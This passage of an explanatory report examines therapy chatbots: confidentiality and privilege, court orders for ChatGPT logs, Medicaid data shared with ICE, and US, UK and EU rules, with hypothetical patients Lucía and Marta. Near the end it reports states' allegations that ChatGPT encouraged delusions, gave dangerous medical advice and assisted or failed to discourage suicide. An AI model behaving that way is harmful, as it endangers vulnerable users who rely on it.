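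HIPAA also sets no retention period for medical records, but Arizona generally requires providers to keep an adult's records for at least six years after the last treatment. A clinic therefore needs to decide whether to include the whole conversation in Lucía's record or only the therapist's note about it.

The ChatGPT entries in the table reflect OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, but a court can override those terms. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

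Companies outside HIPAA still have to keep their privacy promises. The online counselling company BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had shared clients' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising. The payment came years after many of those clients had given BetterHelp their information.

### Why a chatbot has no therapist's privilege

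A therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't by itself stop a judge from demanding records, and HIPAA allows a clinic to comply with a court order. Privilege is a separate right to keep certain conversations out of court.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't force anyone to disclose confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient during diagnosis or treatment. Redmond, a police officer, had seen a licensed social worker for counselling after she shot a man dead. The man's family sued her and wanted the social worker's notes. The Court reasoned that patients who feared disclosure wouldn't speak frankly, so without the privilege much of the evidence would never exist. State courts have their own versions of this privilege.

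ChatGPT has no licence, so a conversation with it ordinarily falls outside this privilege. Similarly, in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that its maker's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. He left open whether the exchanges would have been privileged if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude. By analogy, Lucía's messages have a better claim to privilege if her therapist assigned the app and reads them, but a clinic shouldn't promise her that a court will agree.

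Even what patients tell a human therapist isn't always protected. Patients can lose the privilege by relying on their mental state in a case, as an asylum seeker might by submitting a psychologist's report about trauma. Immigration courts also don't have to follow the federal rules of evidence. In 2020, Hannah Dreier reported in *The Washington Post* on Kevin Euceda, a Honduran teenager who told a therapist at a government-funded shelter about his time with a gang. The government passed the therapist's notes to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose lawyers used them against him in immigration court.

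### Medicaid data and ICE

People who enrolled in Medicaid used to get an explicit assurance that the government wouldn't use their information for immigration enforcement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. The National Health Law Program (2026) states in its lawsuit over the practice that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began sharing Medicaid data with ICE for that purpose in the summer of 2025.

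California and other states sued in July 2025. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped HHS from sharing Medicaid data from those states for immigration purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025). In December he allowed some sharing to resume. HHS may give ICE the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country illegally, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025). Chhabria kept the block on broader sharing because the government hadn't made clear what else it would share or why.

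Court filings show that in January 2026 Medicaid officials improperly shared data about millions of people with immigration officials, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported in July. ICE passed the data to Palantir, which says the dataset is gone. Palantir is a data analytics company that operates an app showing ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may face deportation.

In September 2026, Judge Chhabria barred ICE from the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the states and the government to work out how to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. They include people with Temporary Protected Status and people allowed to stay under DACA, a programme for those who arrived as children.

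The dispute is over information that identifies people and shows where they live, not what they told a therapist or chatbot. If Lucía's clinic billed Medicaid for her care, it would send her personal details and a diagnosis but not her messages. ICE might therefore find her through her insurance even if nobody read her messages.

Fear of this kind probably keeps some immigrants from care, but the best evidence is about public benefits. The Urban Institute's *One in Seven Adults in Immigrant Families Reported Avoiding Public Benefit Programs in 2018* covered families worried about their chances of permanent residence. Alsan and Yang's *Fear and the Safety Net* examined a programme that sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to immigration authorities. As the programme expanded, Hispanic citizens became less likely to use food stamps and subsidised insurance, although they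 couldn't be deported. Neither study measured therapy or chatbot use.

### Demands for chatbot records

Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, have already obtained records from a chatbot company. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify the person behind certain ChatGPT prompts. The investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, so the case isn't evidence that the department has used ChatGPT records to find people without visas.

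Immigration officials could try to obtain a user's conversations with an administrative subpoena, which they can issue without a judge's approval. If the company refuses, they have to go to court to enforce it. In 2025, OpenAI's published policy required a warrant for the content of conversations but only a subpoena or similar order for account details. Officials could therefore find it easier to obtain a user's name and email address than a message about a visa.

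The conversations may be even easier to read on the phone itself. US border agents can search a traveller's phone without a warrant, and a partner who knows Lucía's passcode can read everything in the app. In Jordan, some participants in the STARS trial shared a phone with their family, and a company's privacy policy doesn't prevent relatives from reading what is on a shared phone.

### Ways to store less

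Developers can protect conversations by keeping them away from other companies, by deleting them sooner or by never linking them to a name.

| Design | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local hosting on the clinic's own computers | No outside AI company receives the message | A court can order the clinic to produce its copy |
| Short retention | After a few weeks there is little left to demand | A court can order the clinic or company to stop deleting |
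| No retention by the LLM company | The company keeps no copy once it has replied | The clinic or app maker may keep one |
| No real names or immigration details | Messages are harder to link to a person | A phone number, internet address or life story may identify the user |
| Storage only on the user's phone | The company has no conversations to hand over | Anyone who unlocks the phone can read them |

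Rosie's makers chose local hosting, but a clinic that does the same needs someone to maintain and secure the server. It may also have to use a smaller model that responds less appropriately in languages such as Bengali. A large commercial LLM might serve a Bengali speaker better, under a contract that forbids the provider from keeping conversations or training on them, but the clinic would have to trust another company with those conversations.

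Deleting conversations is also risky. If a chatbot gives a suicidal patient bad advice and the conversation is deleted that night, nobody can find out what went wrong. A clinic could keep conversations for 30 days so that staff can check alerts and complaints, then keep only a note the therapist has approved. For Lucía, the note could record "fear of losing her home and family" without mentioning the visa, unless her treatment requires it. The clinic must set this schedule in advance, because deleting records after a court has demanded them can be a crime.

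The chatbot can also avoid collecting a user's immigration status. It rarely needs this information to teach a breathing exercise, so it shouldn't ask. If Lucía mentions her status anyway, the app could remind her who can read the conversation and offer to delete that sentence.

### State laws on therapy chatbots

In October 2026, sixteen US states had laws on mental health or companion chatbots. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide published by the app company Veisund, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Eleven states have laws on "companion" chatbots, with some overlap between the two groups. The companion chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

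#### Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, is the model for the strictest laws. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

The Act also limits how therapists may use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and records, including therapy notes. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use, and accepting general terms of service doesn't count. Therapists may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", which the Act defines to include guidance, therapeutic strategies and emotional support in a clinical or professional setting.

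Marta's thought record would almost certainly count. In Chicago, her therapist could give her a paper worksheet but couldn't assign an app that talks her through the same questions, even if the therapist read every reply. A therapist's approval can make an AI-drafted treatment plan lawful, but the Act has no such exception for an AI's conversations with clients.

The Act also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". A filter that flags suicidal messages arguably does that, so a therapist who adds one to make a chatbot safer might break another part of the law. How the Act applies to psychiatrists is less clear, because its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians.

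Marta could still talk to ChatGPT about her manager every night. The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it restricts companies and professionals rather than people looking for help. Illinois therefore restricts supervised use of a chatbot more tightly than unsupervised use of a general-purpose one.

#### Other states

| State | What the law does | May a therapist assign a chatbot? |
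|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Bans AI that claims to be a therapist or is specifically programmed to do a therapist's work, and restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care | Probably not for treatment |
| Rhode Island | Follows the Illinois law closely | Probably not for treatment |
| Vermont | Bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Unclear |
| Tennessee | Bans advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Yes |
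| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots but regulates disclosure, data and advertising | Yes |

The answers in the last column are inferences from Moen's summaries, so a therapist should check the statute before relying on them. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) also lists Colorado, Maine and Tennessee, though Tennessee's law covers only how companies describe their products.

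Utah's law deals most directly with privacy. A chatbot's maker may not sell or share users' health information or messages, or use those messages to target advertisements. The chatbot must disclose that it isn't human before the first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks. A company that files a safety policy has a defence if the state takes action against it. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $15,000 in Nevada. A court could still order the company to produce a conversation.

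#### California

California nearly adopted a law like Illinois's. Senate Bill 903 would have barred AI from independently interacting with clients, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, partly because a professional would have had to directly approve even routine screening results.

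Newsom signed another bill the same day. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) forbids clinics to let AI independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. A chatbot that helps with exercises a therapist has chosen could probably comply. The law also places "health care chatbots" under California's medical confidentiality law, which treats a patient's immigration status as medical information. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

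The new confidentiality rule covers only chatbots marketed as supporting health services. If Lucía lived in Los Angeles and used an app advertised for anxiety, its maker would have to protect her message about the visa the way a clinic must. If she typed it into a chatbot advertised as a general assistant, the rule probably wouldn't apply.

### Medical device rules

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software mainly according to its intended use. A program marketed as a treatment for depression is a medical device, while one that offers general tips for stress usually isn't. ChatGPT can therefore discuss depression with millions of people without FDA authorisation, but a company that wants to sell a chatbot as a depression treatment needs that authorisation.

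On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical LLM therapist prescribed to adults with major depression, then versions available without a prescription or for children. The committee discussed the evidence and monitoring such a device would need, but it can only advise, so the meeting changed no rules. When the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026, it kept the exemption for low-risk products.

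FDA rules allow software to supplement a clinician's care. In 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, an app with brain-training exercises and short CBT lessons, for adults who take an antidepressant and are under a clinician's care. Rejoyn isn't a chatbot. Under a separate policy, the FDA doesn't enforce device rules against some low-risk programs that help psychiatric patients practise coping skills. A scripted chatbot that offers one breathing exercise a day might fit that policy, but an LLM that conducts a whole CBT session would be much less likely to.

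#### The UK and the EU

UK regulation also depends first on a product's purpose. Under February 2025 guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a digital mental health tool is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as displaying information. Makers can assess and register the lowest-risk devices themselves, but higher classes need approval from an outside body. These rules do not forbid therapists from assigning a chatbot. NHS services already use Limbic's products, though an NHS service must also carry out its own clinical safety assessment.

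The EU regulates such a product both as a medical device and as AI. The AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI and bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause serious harm. A chatbot that needs outside certification as a medical device generally counts as high-risk, which adds duties on data quality, risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, a therapist in Berlin may assign a chatbot, subject to device, privacy and professional rules.

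### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of these rules apply to products sold for therapy or companionship, so state attorneys general have turned to general consumer law against ChatGPT. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena demanded records on how the company handles health data, keeps users engaged and treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

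Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more states followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

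These suits could affect people without a therapist more than a therapy ban would, because they concern the product many already use. But they would protect an immigrant's privacy only if a settlement or judgment also limited what OpenAI stores. A settlement that required more monitoring for suicide risk could even lead the company to store more.

### The case for and against bans

Supporters of bans argue that people in distress can't easily tell good treatment from a program that only sounds caring. Illinois's regulator, Mario Treto, said patients deserve qualified professionals instead of programs that produce harmful answers from material found across the internet, according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. Licensed therapists are trained, have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence. Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025), in *Public Health Risk Management,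 Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, also want clinicians to oversee LLMs, but they think LLMs can have a role in supporting therapists.

*Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the state said the law would protect the jobs of behavioural health providers as well as patients' safety. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't help someone who can't find a Spanish-speaking therapist.

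Opponents argue that a ban can remove the only help some people have. Many uninsured people already ask AI for mental health advice, and a ban does little to stop them. It may remove a chatbot that researchers have tested and clinicians monitor, such as Therabot, and leave people with a general-purpose one not designed for treatment.

Supporters can reply that a cheap chatbot may give governments and insurers an excuse not to train or pay more therapists, and that Kai users' interest in therapy fell. Neither point justifies forbidding a therapist to assign a chatbot for homework, since the therapist's patient is already in treatment.

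Lawmakers could ban companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist, as Tennessee and California do, and still let therapists assign chatbots to patients. They could require the therapist to choose the exercises, review the results and arrange for someone to answer alerts in the patient's language. They could also ban companies from selling what users type, as Utah does. For someone in Lucía's position, the law should also limit how long the company may keep her messages, because a promise not to sell them wouldn't stop the government from demanding them.
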